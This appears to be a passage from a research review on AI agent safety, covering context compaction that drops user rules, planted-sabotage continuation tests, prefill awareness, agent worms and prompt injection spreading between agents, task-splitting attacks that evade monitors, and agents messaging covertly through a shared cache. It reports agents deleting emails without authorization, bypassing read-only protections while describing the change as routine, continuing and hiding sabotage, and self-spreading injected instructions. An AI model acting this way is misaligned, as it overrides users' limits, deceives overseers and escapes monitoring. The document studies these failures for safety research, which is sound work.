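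In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that the agent bulk-deleted hundreds of emails, but the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* records only an attempt to delete them. Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction to wait. The same setup had worked for weeks on a small test inbox.

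Yue wasn't certain of the cause. She had removed instructions telling the agent to be proactive, and thought she might have missed one. A screenshot described by Willison also shows the agent still running commands after she told it three times to stop. Losing the original instruction doesn't explain that, though the software may not have passed on her messages in time.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation with GPT-OSS-120B in *Lost in Context Compaction*. Across 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, it received a message to continue that didn't authorize any deletions, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions. The summary had lost the user's rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions (8%) where the summary had kept the rule.

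Repeating the rule in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13, so the loss of the rule explains more than half of them. The remaining 13 may reflect what the summary added. In the session that Wang and colleagues reproduce, the summary dropped the rule and also described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions. That error is more like a planted order than a precedent.

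*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides stronger evidence that the missing rule is the cause. Seven models received a rule in the conversation, did some harmless work and then got a request that broke the rule. They never carried out the request while the full conversation was in the context, but did so 30% of the time after compaction and 47% of the time when they were given no rule at all. Chen then edited one summary by hand. The agent broke the rule 60% of the time when it was removed from the summary, and never when it was restored.

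The model that wrote the summary mattered more than the one that acted on it. Three agents broke the rules 7–13% of the time when GLM-5.1 wrote the summaries, compared with 33–93% when DeepSeek-V4-Flash did. Chen forced the summaries to be short, and longer ones kept more of the rules. Summarization did not affect rules in a system message that the software preserved.

Estimates of how often summaries lose rules vary greatly. Wang and colleagues found that only 17% survived on average, but they mostly used small models and inserted the rules into long records, many stitched together from unrelated conversations. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) examined 44 real coding sessions and found that 81% of users' requirements survived the next summary. Summaries dropped about 6% of the requirements for what to build, but 36% of those about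 how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone.

They also gave frontier models long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two. The number grew because each summary builds on the last and nothing restores a missing rule. Models differed widely, with an average of 0.5 rules missing from Claude Opus 4.6's summaries and 2.7 from GPT-5.3-Codex's. But the agents that cheated had started before the first summary, so missing rules can't explain why they began.

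A simple remedy is to store rules separately and add them back after every summary. In Chen's tests, this eliminated violations for all seven models, and a similar method used by Wang and colleagues preserved over 90% of the rules. Restoring the rules would do little against the influence of precedent, since the instruction was present throughout the experiments by Menon and colleagues.

Compaction can also turn an ordinary long run into a handoff from another agent. Codex introduces the summary to the continuing agent with the words "Another language model started to solve this problem", as reproduced in *Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (2026). The agent therefore receives its own earlier work as if another model had done it. This might make it more likely to question the work, but the experiments on inherited drift didn't test the effect of labeling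 the work this way.

### Whether drift is a suppressed behavior

The drift score measures how faithfully an agent follows its assigned goal, whatever that goal is. Buying low-emission stocks counts as drift only because the system prompt called for something else. It is not a suppressed behavior, because training has not made it rare. In the hospital setting, drift means treating the sickest patients first, which many people would consider the better conduct.

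Disregarding the system prompt could count as the suppressed behavior, since developers train models not to do it and the newer models almost never did it in 30 steps of their own. This description fits Qwen better than Gemini or the standard version of Claude. Qwen obeyed the system prompt more often in a direct conflict but still abandoned it after inheriting a bad record. Gemini and Claude disregarded the system prompt as soon as a user asked them to, so training had hardly suppressed this behavior in them.

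A summary can delete a rule from the context, but it doesn't change what the model learned in training, so losing the rule seems to bring back very little behavior that training has suppressed. In Chen's experiment, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a ban on emailing outsiders, but by only 6 points for acts that models tend to refuse anyway. Violations of rules against revealing a customer's Social Security number or switching off security logs didn't rise at all.

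Earlier behavior in a model's context can override its training, as many-shot jailbreaking did with Claude 2.0. Menon and colleagues show that such precedent can still redirect several newer models when they choose between two acceptable investments. To show that it also brings back behavior that training suppressed, an experiment would have to hand the model a record of another agent doing something training forbids, such as sabotage.

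## Half-finished sabotage and whether models know the work is not theirs

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has given models such a record. Its April 2026 paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, covers four Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

### The continuation test

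Each model played a research agent working inside an AI company. The 297 scenarios varied the purpose and method of the research, and whether the work would threaten the tested model's continued operation. The model carried out the whole task without human help, and then language-model graders and human reviewers searched the record for sabotage. The graders flagged a few runs, but the reviewers traced these to grading mistakes and found no sabotage. An earlier round of tests, described in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), also found no clear sabotage by GPT-5 or three older Claude models.

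UK AISI tested whether models would continue sabotage they appeared to have already started. It had a separate model write realistic accounts of an agent sabotaging safety research, including the agent's reasoning. It cut each account off partway and gave it to the tested model as that model's own history of the task. The tested model could point out and repair the damage or actively continue the sabotage. Mythos Preview continued it in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4%, Opus 4.6 in 3% and Opus 4.7 in none.

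These cases fit the definition of suppressed behavior better than the drift experiments do. None of the models sabotaged research without the planted history, and the history shows an agent's intentions but contains no instructions. For three of the four models, the result supports the weak form of the forced-prefix idea. A useful control would present the same sabotage as a report on another agent's work.

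The effect is small, however. The rate is at most 7%, which does not support the strong form. Struppek and colleagues got harmful answers to most requests with a single kind of forced prefix, though the behaviors and models differ too much for a direct comparison.

UK AISI also compared each model's private reasoning with the work it presented, in cases where the history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model continued the sabotage. Mythos Preview reasoned about the sabotage but presented its work as harmless in 65% of these cases, compared with 8% for Sonnet 4.6 and 5% for Opus 4.6. If those cases are typical, Mythos Preview covertly continued the sabotage after about 4.6% of all the planted histories (0.65 × 7%).

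UK AISI is uncertain what causes this difference. Mythos Preview may have copied the record more completely. A saboteur normally hides the sabotage, so a model that continued the whole pattern would hide it too. Whatever the cause, the mismatch makes it unlikely that Mythos Preview failed to notice what the earlier steps were doing.

### Results for other versions and later models

An earlier checkpoint of Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 12% of cases, according to the model's system card, so further training reduced the tendency but didn't remove it. In the card, Anthropic said it was disappointed by the result but believed the weakness was fairly narrow.

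Anthropic's own audits give that description some support. An investigator model sets up a scenario for the tested model and sometimes inserts harmful turns written in the tested model's voice. A judge model scores how badly the tested model behaves afterward. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, released in June 2026, scored about the same as Sonnet 4.6 on this measure and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Mythos Preview therefore resisted planted turns better than Sonnet 4.6 in the audits, although it continued sabotage more often in UK AISI's test. The audits mix many kinds of misconduct, including help with fraud and weapons, so Mythos Preview's weakness may be specific to sabotaged research.

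Newer models haven't become steadily more resistant. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 improved on Sonnet 4.6 in most respects but was slightly more susceptible to planted turns. UK AISI's series of tests has a gap because Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*.

### Recognizing a test

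A model might behave well in the continuation test because it recognizes the situation as a test. When UK AISI asked, all four models could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use. One comparison used transcripts made with the same software as the planted histories. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.6 distinguished these from real transcripts with 80% accuracy, Mythos Preview with 74% and Sonnet 4.6 with 68%. During the continuation test itself, Opus 4.6 raised the possibility of a test in only 0.5% of cases, Mythos Preview in 2.2% and Sonnet 4.6 in 3.9%.

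In these figures, the models that were better at telling the transcripts apart did not consistently continue less sabotage. Of the three, Opus 4.6 was the most accurate and continued the least sabotage, but Mythos Preview was second in accuracy and continued the most. Three models are too few to show much about whether recognition and sabotage are related.

Making tests more realistic solves only part of the problem. In the earlier round, the institute's test software resembled a real deployment so closely that models could barely tell ordinary test tasks from real ones, but the sabotage scenarios still stood out as tests. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* concludes that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable because it comes from the task itself.

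A model may also recognize that someone else wrote its history. This ability, called prefill awareness, could undermine any experiment that plants text in a model's history.

### Asking models who wrote the history

*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, by Andy Wang, Parv Mahajan, David Africa and colleagues, includes a continuation test that predates UK AISI's. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote 500 histories of agents taking plainly forbidden actions, such as copying out a model's weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. The researchers cut each history just before a bad action in its last quarter and asked the tested model for one more response.

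GPT-5.2 avoided further misconduct 94% of the time and Claude Haiku 4.5 about 92%, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so only 76% of the time and the much older Claude 3 Haiku 58%. A model's release date predicted its result better than its size did. So the models continued the misconduct 6% to 42% of the time, mostly higher rates than in UK AISI's test. The rates may be higher because these models are older, the histories were further along, or the grader counted any misconduct in the response.

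Most models that stopped rarely told the user what had happened. Opus 4.5 acknowledged the earlier misconduct most often, in 48% of its responses, while most models did so in under 10%. An agent that returns to legitimate work without reporting the misconduct leaves the damage in place, so a model can fail seriously even if it rarely continues the misconduct.

The researchers then asked each model whether it had written the earlier messages or someone had inserted them. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the planted histories. To know what this figure means, one also needs to know how often the model disowns misconduct that really is its own. The usual summary combines the two:

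$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big[P(\text{"not me"} \mid \text{planted}) + P(\text{"me"} \mid \text{own})\big].$$

If Opus 4.5 would also disown 88% of its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy is (0.88 + 0.12)/2 = 0.5, the same as guessing. If it would always admit to its own misconduct, its balanced accuracy is 0.94. The researchers couldn't measure how often it would admit to its own misconduct because it is hard to get a model to commit such extreme misconduct unaided. Their question also mentioned that text might have been inserted, and they asked it after the model had acted, so the 88% doesn't show that Opus 4.5 considered who wrote the history when it chose its response.

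### A benchmark of harmless preferences

To get a proper control, the researchers used questions with no right answer, such as whether the model prefers indie games or blockbusters. They wrote 1,527 questions, reworded each seven times, and kept only those that a model answered the same way every time, which left 652 for Opus 4.5. They then planted text that argued for the option the model doesn't choose, and compared the results with those for untouched conversations.

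The researchers planted text in one of three places: the model's reasoning, the start of its answer, or a complete earlier reply. In the main experiment, the tested model had written this text on the researchers' instructions, so the style was fairly close to its own. The researchers counted a text as detected if the model later said that someone had inserted it, and as resisted if the model's final answer departed from the planted position. The table shows the results for Opus 4.5.

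| Place of the planted text | Detected | Detected but followed anyway | Resisted without being detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the answer | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Earlier reply | 9% | 4% | 28% |

Opus 4.5 never disowned an untouched conversation, so its detections were real. But it usually followed an opening it later identified as foreign, and it often rejected an earlier reply it later accepted as its own. In one case, a planted reply recommended an open-plan office. Opus 4.5 switched to a private nook and explained that its first answer "leaned toward what sounds good socially". Across eight models, three positions and both directions of argument, the correlation between detection and resistance was only 0.08.

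This matters for the continuation tests because they measure resistance. If models behaved well mainly because they recognized planted text, resistance should have been higher in the models and conditions with more detection, but it was hardly higher.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 331 items about ethics and traits such as power-seeking, and the results support the same conclusion. When the planted reasoning took the side that Opus 4.5 rejects, the model's resistance rose from 48.7% to 86.8%, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the planted text fell from 67.2% to 52.7%, close to chance. It treated the text as its own mistake or attributed it to a leading question. Opus 4.5 can evidently reject bad reasoning that it mistakes for its own.

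That result is hard to reconcile with the 88% from the misconduct histories. Writing style may explain part of the gap, since Gemini wrote those histories. It may also be easier for a model to deny writing a long record of extreme misconduct than a few sentences of bad moral reasoning.

### Style, success and formatting

Style strongly affected detection in the Claude models. When another model reworded the planted text without changing its argument, the odds that Opus 4.5 would detect it rose by a factor of 4.7. For Haiku 4.5 the factor was 22.7, but for Gemini 3 Flash the rewording made no difference. It had no clear effect on resistance in Opus 4.5, which depended mainly on whether the text opposed the model's preference. (The definition of resistance partly guarantees this, because a model has no reason to depart from a position it already holds.)

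In the reverse experiment, the researchers made planted text less conspicuous by giving its writer five of the tested model's genuine answers to imitate. Detection by Opus 4.5 fell from 34% to 6% for planted reasoning, and from 35% and 9% to zero in the other two positions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's detection of planted reasoning fell from 89% to 4%. Resistance also fell in the Claude models, though by less. So a foreign style seems to help a model resist to some extent, even if detection and resistance are mostly separate.

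Models detected some of the planted text simply because of how the researchers had inserted it. Customers can't write directly into a closed model's hidden reasoning, so the researchers put imitation reasoning in the visible answer, after an opening tag. When Opus 4.5 explained why it had judged planted reasoning to be foreign, it cited unusual structure 97% of the time, usually meaning the tag.

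The researchers also collected 17,835 longer transcripts of harmless coding, other agent tasks and ordinary chats, and asked models whether they had written them. With one wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% on coding and 74% on chats. When the question didn't mention that someone might have inserted text, Opus 4.5 fell to 54% on coding. This much variation suggests that the models can't dependably tell whether they wrote something.

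Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the work had succeeded, though success was a misleading clue. Gemini claimed a successful transcript that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had written and added, "I remember the whole thinking process." Opus 4.6 made the opposite mistake and disowned almost every transcript, including most of its own successful ones.

Formatting also affected the results. The researchers' software had added tags to GPT-5.2's messages when it reloaded them from a file. A person viewing the transcript couldn't see these tags, but the tested model could, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence of tampering. Leaving them in changed its answers about who wrote the chat transcripts by 24 percentage points. A tester who hadn't inspected the raw requests might have mistaken this effect for self-recognition.

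### What models say when nobody asks

Models almost never say unprompted that the work might not be theirs. In another experiment, the researchers replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations with text from a different source. They then asked 14 models to estimate the chance that someone had changed the turn. The best, Opus 4.6, scored 0.80, where guessing scores 0.5. Several older GPT models scored below 0.5.

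The researchers then gave the models the same conversations and asked them to continue. Every model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, whether or not anyone had replaced a turn. In one conversation, a distressed user was talking about a Holocaust denier, and the replacement turn apologized for not knowing the software tool LangChain. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it responded to the user's distress and ignored the apology.

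This agrees with the finding by Napa and colleagues that models rarely notice edits to their reasoning without a warning. The models were also about as likely to carry on as normal after a replaced turn as after an original one, which matters because a model that says nothing could still act on a suspicion. Most of the replacements were harmless, so this experiment can't show what a model would do about a suspicious record of sabotage.

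Warning Opus 4.5 in the system prompt that some of its text might be planted raised its resistance to opposing text by 17 to 45 percentage points, depending on the position. The model also abandoned its own genuine positions more often, up to 12% of the time for earlier replies, compared with about 1% without the warning.

### How planted histories can mislead

If a model has to begin sabotage before it can continue it, then the risk of sustained sabotage in real use is

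$$P(\text{sustained}) = P(\text{start}) \times P(\text{continue} \mid \text{own start}).$$

A continuation test measures how often a model continues text that someone else started. It doesn't measure either factor, and the rate it gives can overstate or understate the overall risk.

This estimate is too high if real models never begin sabotage. UK AISI and Anthropic both caution that the planted histories may not arise in practice. None of the 297 scenarios produced unprompted sabotage, but that sets only a rough limit on the first factor, the rate at which models begin it. If the scenarios were independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/297, or 1%. Multiplying that by the 7% measured for Mythos Preview gives at most about 0.07%.

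That calculation is too optimistic. A model that began sabotage for its own reasons would still be inclined to sabotage at the next step, so it would probably continue more than 7% of the time. A model given a planted history may have no such inclination. A model may also trust a record more if it believes the record is its own. Anthropic found in 2025 that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's control once it believed it had begun one. *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* recounts that Anthropic described this as "a form of over-deference" to a past instance of the model. The paper also cites work by Khullar and colleagues, who found that models judge actions more favorably when the actions appear to be their own.

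Prefill awareness makes the underestimate worse. A misaligned model could pass every continuation test by reporting the misconduct in planted histories, and still continue its own. It would have to recognize planted histories consistently and never expose its own misconduct by mistake. The models tested so far aren't nearly that consistent, although Opus 4.5 detected up to 95% of planted reasoning when the researchers phrased the question to help it.

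Most of these problems don't arise when one model takes over a task that another has begun, as in the experiments on inherited goal drift. UK AISI points out that this may happen when several models share a research project. Another model really did write the earlier history, and any clues that reveal this are also present in real use. The continuation rates are then fairly direct evidence of what the second model would do, provided that the first model's sabotage resembles the planted kind.

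### Audits that start from real coding sessions

Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, replaced the invented history with a real one. They took 100 sessions with no known misconduct from a public collection of people's sessions with Claude Code. A language model chose a natural place to cut each session. For up to three exchanges after the cut, an auditor, DeepSeek V4 Flash, wrote the user's messages and the tool results, and a tested model wrote the agent's side. Judges counted only what the tested model did after the cut.

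The audits tested for overeagerness, meaning actions that exceed what the user authorized but still serve the user's task. In one scenario, the agent's login failed and a colleague's login was in a nearby file. In another, a file the agent needed to edit was read-only. In the third, the user asked questions but never requested a change. Lim and Neo ran all three scenarios on all 100 sessions with each of Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro, for a total of 900 audits.

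The real history made the audits much more convincing. A judge compared 90 of the audits with genuine sessions and picked the more realistic of each pair. It picked the audit 42% of the time, close to the 43% for the untouched source sessions in the same comparison. When the auditor invented the scenario from nothing, the judge picked the audit only 29% of the time. None of the models stated outright that it was in a test, and only five of the 900 audits contained any sign of suspicion. The comparison is limited because the 90 audits came from only ten sessions and the judge was the same model as the auditor.

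Results depended more on the scenario than on the model. Agents used the colleague's login in 1–6% of audits. They changed files when only asked a question in 6–31%, Kimi K3 most often. They got around the read-only protection in 87–94%, often reporting the change as a routine repair. Some may have taken the protection for a fault, so Lim and Neo repeated this scenario with a project rule against editing such files. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro then never got around the protection, but Kimi K3 still did in 13 of 100 audits. In one of them, it called the rule "a hard constraint" in its reasoning and then looked for a way around it.

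These histories contained no known misconduct for the agents to continue, so the audits can't show how often a model continues sabotage. They do show why a test of that needs a harmless history for comparison. If the read-only scenario had followed a record of broken rules, a tester might have blamed the record for behavior that occurs in nine out of ten audits without it.

The audits also leave open whether the tested models could tell that the work was not theirs. Claude wrote the agent's side of every session, and none of the tested models was a Claude model. Lim and Neo note that a model might notice that it did not write the history and behave differently. Their scan looked for signs that a model suspected a test, but not for signs that it questioned who wrote the record.

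Anthropic has come closer to using a model's own record. It selected internal Claude Code sessions in which Mythos Preview or Opus 4.6 had done something destructive without permission, such as deleting files or stopping other people's jobs. It cut each session just before the destructive step and had both models choose the next action. Anthropic used sessions from both models because continuing another model's session might have affected the result. Mythos Preview was less destructive than Opus 4.6 regardless of which model's sessions they continued. The same method can't yet measure sabotage, because it requires sessions in which a model began the sabotage itself, and UK AISI's unprompted tests produced none.

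## Instructions and behavior that spread between agents

When several agents share a job, one agent usually receives a message or file that another produced, and rarely the other's full record. It may give that message or file more authority than it would give a web page.

### How one agent's output reaches another

One agent's output can reach another as a user message, a tool result or a shared file, and the route affects how much authority the text has. On OpenClaw, the agent platform involved in the inbox incident, messages from other agents arrive through ordinary chat channels. Each agent also keeps files of instructions for itself, which the software loads into the system prompt at the start of every session. If an agent copies another agent's suggestion from chat into one of these files, the suggestion will have the system prompt's authority, the highest in the context, in later sessions.

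An agent also has more reason to follow instructions from another agent than from a web page. A page about train times shouldn't contain instructions, but a message from a supervising agent usually does, and the system works only if the receiver follows them. The usual ranking of system, user and tool text has no separate level for messages from other agents. *Beyond Single-Model Injection* (2026) identifies 14 routes for injecting instructions into multi-agent systems. On a test system with six agents, the attacks succeeded 31.2% of the time, and four changes to the system's architecture reduced this to 4.2%.

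Agents can pass on both instructions and behavior. In relay, an agent copies a planted instruction into its output and the next agent obeys it, which is prompt injection through an intermediate agent. In contagion, an agent adopts a peer's behavior without being told to. This is closer to a forced prefix than relay is, because the peer's behavior cues the agent to continue it.

### Self-copying instructions

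In 2024, three projects showed that agents can pass instructions on to other agents. In one, Stav Cohen and colleagues built Morris II, a worm that copies itself from one email assistant to the next. An infected email contains instructions to carry out a harmful task and to copy the instructions themselves into the assistant's output. The assistant's software stores the email and retrieves it while drafting a later message, which then includes the instructions. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the test used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five generated messages compromised a new assistant. The recipient didn't have to click on anything, but the software had to store and process incoming mail automatically.

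Lee and Tiwari (2024), in *Prompt Infection*, arranged agents running on GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 Turbo in a chain. The first agent read a document containing planted text, and the others, such as a summarizer and an editor, worked on what they received. The text instructed each agent to drop its own job, do the attacker's and repeat the text to the next agent. Lee and Tiwari compared this with a version that instructed the first agent to pass on an order but didn't instruct later agents to copy it. When agents saw only part of the earlier messages, this second version did poorly at compromising more than two of them. The self-copying version reached agents further down the chain, though it succeeded about 20% less often than when every agent saw the full history.

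They also simulated a town where GPT-4o agents talked in random pairs, starting with one infected agent. The instruction reached all 10 agents in the smallest town by turn 4.7 on average, and reached everyone in towns of up to 50. The spread depended on the agents' memory. Each agent recalled only three memories at a time, chosen partly by an importance score that a model assigned. The planted text included a demand for the top score, and GPT-4o gave it 10 out of 10. Without that demand, the text scored 1.94 and the infection died out after three turns.

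One defense put the sending agent's name in front of each message so that the receiver could distinguish it from the user's messages. Alone, this lowered the attack's success by only 5%. Knowing that a message comes from another agent doesn't help much when the receiver's job is to act on such messages. Lee and Tiwari stopped every attack by combining the name with a special symbol that marked text from other agents, but they tested only hand-written attacks.

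### The spread equation

Gu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Smith*, spread an image instead of written instructions. They altered a picture, too slightly for people to notice, until the small vision model LLaVA-1.5 responded to it with a harmful sentence they had chosen. Each agent kept an album of pictures it had seen. In every round the agents formed pairs, and one agent in each pair searched its album for a picture and asked the other about it. The researchers also designed the altered picture so that this search would pick it.

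Let $c_t$ be the share of agents carrying the image in round $t$. Let $\beta$ be the chance that a questioner carrying the image infects a partner who lacks it, and $\gamma$ the chance that a carrier loses it during a round, for example because newer pictures push it out of the album. In a large population,

$$c_{t+1} = (1-\gamma)\,c_t + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\beta\, c_t(1-c_t).$$

The first term counts the carriers that keep the image, and the second counts the new ones. The factor of one half is there because only the questioner in each pair can pass the image on.

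Suppose, with invented numbers, that $\beta = 0.8$, $\gamma = 0.1$ and one agent in 256 carries the image at the start. While carriers are rare, their share grows by a factor of about $1 - 0.1 + 0.4 = 1.3$ per round. It reaches 5% after 10 rounds, 41% after 20 and 73% after 30. It then levels off at

$$1 - \frac{2\gamma}{\beta} = 1 - \frac{0.2}{0.8} = 75\%,$$

where losses cancel out new infections. If $\gamma$ were 0.4 or higher, the image would die out. In general this happens whenever $\beta \le 2\gamma$, so a defense can stop the spread without blocking every transmission. Without such a defense, a large population offers little protection, because the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of agents. With $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = 0$, infecting a billion agents takes only about 14 more rounds than infecting a million.

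In simulations with 256 agents, nearly all had produced the harmful sentence by round 24. Gu and colleagues also ran a simulation with a million agents, and almost all were infected before round 32. To save computing time, they started this run with the image planted in 1,024 agents, although the paper's introduction describes the run as starting from a single agent.

Gu and colleagues chose sentences that LLaVA had not complied with in an earlier check, so the image made the model produce output it normally avoided. But they had computed the image to produce those exact words, and ordinary messages are not made this way. In the same setup, written orders to produce and spread harmful content infected no agents.

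### A worm on a real agent platform

*AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested a worm made of written instructions on an unmodified version of OpenClaw with five newer models. An infected agent tries to persuade another agent to add the worm to the instruction file it loads at startup. The infected agent can share a link to a web page, recommend a skill from OpenClaw's public marketplace or send the instructions directly. An attack counted as successful only if the victim saved the worm, ran the attacker's task after a restart and then passed the worm on while answering a harmless message.

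| Model | Web link | Marketplace skill | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 42% | 87% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |

The attacker succeeded in 63% of the 2,250 trials overall. The attacker had up to three attempts of eight turns each, and the extra attempts helped. On Kimi-K2.5, for example, the first attempt succeeded 22% of the time.

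In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues followed the worm through chains of up to five agents. It traveled 4.8 steps on average through skills and 4.1 through web links, but only 3.0 through direct messages. Skills and web pages stay the same at every step, but each agent has to write a direct message again. The instructions became vaguer with each rewriting, and a coordinator's directive turned into a peer's suggestion.

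Warnings in the agents' own instructions reduced the attack's success rate from 65% to 37% at best on the four models tested. Blocking the agents from running system commands stopped the attacker's task, but the agents still saved the worm and passed it on almost as often as before. Only a sandbox that discards file changes when the session ends stopped the spread completely, because the worm could never reach the startup instructions. Zhang and colleagues examined 50 configurations from GitHub that people were using or had used, and none had the sandbox turned on.

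Other platforms besides OpenClaw are vulnerable. An adapted version of the worm succeeded 57% of the time on Hermes Agent, compared with 91% for the same route on OpenClaw, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) describes a worm that crosses between platforms through saved files. The projections in *AgentWorm* for 40,000 agents are less certain because they assume that every agent meets five peers per cycle and that attacks succeed as often as in the laboratory, where no other messages competed for attention and nobody was watching. Also, none of the five models came from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

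Most of this spread happens because agents obey requests from other agents. In one published trace, the victim reasons that it needs to update its instructions as the other agent requested, and Zhang and colleagues say that such an agent treats the request as a legitimate change of settings. Their figures for GLM-5 suggest that, for at least some models, obedience also depends on what the request is. Direct messages succeeded 62% of the time when the task was to collect information about the computer, but only 16% when it was to fetch further orders from an outside server. This conflicts with their conclusion that success depends entirely on the route and not on the attacker's task.

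### Harmful tasks split between agents

An agent can't object to a harmful purpose that it never sees. *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that drafts text and saves it to a shared file. Days later, a different agent runs a routine job that emails the file to a list of contacts. Each step looks harmless, and nothing in the second agent's context shows why the file was created.

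To test this, an attacking model split a forbidden task into innocent-looking requests. The software carried them out in separate sessions, erasing the conversation between sessions but keeping the files. A final session then combined the results. The attack counted as successful only if the agents refused none of the steps and the final files contained the attack's intended result.

| Model | Asked directly | Best other attack | Split across sessions |
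|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0% | 56.6% | 66.0% |
| GPT-5-nano | 6.6% | 7.6% | 20.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.0% | 35.9% | 36.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30.2% | 58.4% | 76.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.0% | 19.5% | 31.4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 9.4% | 52.8% | 37.1% |

Lin and colleagues report that their split attack gains up to 28 percentage points over earlier attacks, but that figure is a comparison with one earlier attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Compared with the best alternative for each model, the split attack's largest gain was about 18 points, and it did worse on Mistral Small.

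The agents broke a rule in their system prompt, which prohibited them from revealing exact values from their input files. Splitting up the task made it harder for them to see that they were breaking it. Many of the tasks were ordinary, such as reporting the largest transactions in a bank record. Training hasn't made such reports rare, so these results don't show suppressed behavior returning.

Showing a monitor all the requests together helps only partly. A monitoring model recognized 60.4% of successful attacks as harmful when it read each attack's requests in a single conversation, 47.2% when it read the final pieces of the split attacks, and 26.4% when it read the full sequence mixed with unrelated requests. Lin and colleagues propose, but haven't tested, software that labels each file with the session, request and agent that produced it, and shows this record to the monitor whenever an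 agent opens the file. Name tags alone had little effect in *Prompt Infection*, but these labels would also preserve the original request, which the later agent lacks.

### Agents that conform to their peers

Contagion is harder to demonstrate than relay, because an experiment has to compare agents that see a peer's behavior with agents that don't. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, made this comparison using factual questions with one correct answer. They showed 12 open-weight models the same wrong answer from seven peers and counted how often a model switched from the answer it gave when alone to the peers' answer.

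Some versions also described the peers as members of the model's own group or another group. The groups were AI systems and humans, two model families, or two arbitrarily assigned colors.

| Peers who gave the wrong answer | Model answers immediately | Model reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| No group mentioned | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Same group as the model | 16.7% | 8.1% |
| Different group | 7.6% | 5.6% |

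Without reasoning, models followed peers described as AI assistants 17.4% of the time and peers described as humans 11.8% of the time. The rate for humans didn't differ reliably from the rate for unlabeled peers. When the models reasoned first, conformity fell by half, and the overall differences between groups were no longer statistically significant.

A dissenting peer who gave the correct answer didn't reliably help. If the majority belonged to the model's own group and the dissenter to the other, the model followed the majority even more often, 21.4% of the time. In a system that combines models from different companies, an agent that corrects the others could therefore make them more likely to follow a wrong majority.

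The models weighted identical answers differently depending on the labels, so models can take some account of a stated source. But conforming to a wrong answer is an error rather than a suppressed behavior, and the models usually kept their own answer even when seven peers disagreed.

*Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) studies how agents' opinions are affected by those of other agents. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and each had to support one of two opinions. The software repeatedly picked an agent at random, showed it what all the others supported and asked it to choose again. An initial majority could keep a group at an opinion that went against the model's usual preference, but only with some models and some pairs of opinions. The agents only stated opinions, so the experiment doesn't show whether a majority would change what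 they do.

*Mitigating Misalignment Contagion by Steering with Implicit Traits* (2026) measured agents' traits before and after they played games in which each player can gain by exploiting the others. Agents with no assigned personality became more antisocial. Repeating the system prompt didn't prevent this and often made it worse, which would make sense if the agents were following precedent from the games rather than forgetting their instructions. But a competitive game might make a model more antisocial even without badly behaved opponents, and comparing scores from before and after can't separate the effect of the game from the effect of the opponents.

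### A shared message board

The largest known case of agents joining in one another's misconduct happened outside a controlled experiment. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through a specified flaw. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all installed software from the same internal repository. Some found they could leave messages for one another by creating folders in its cache.

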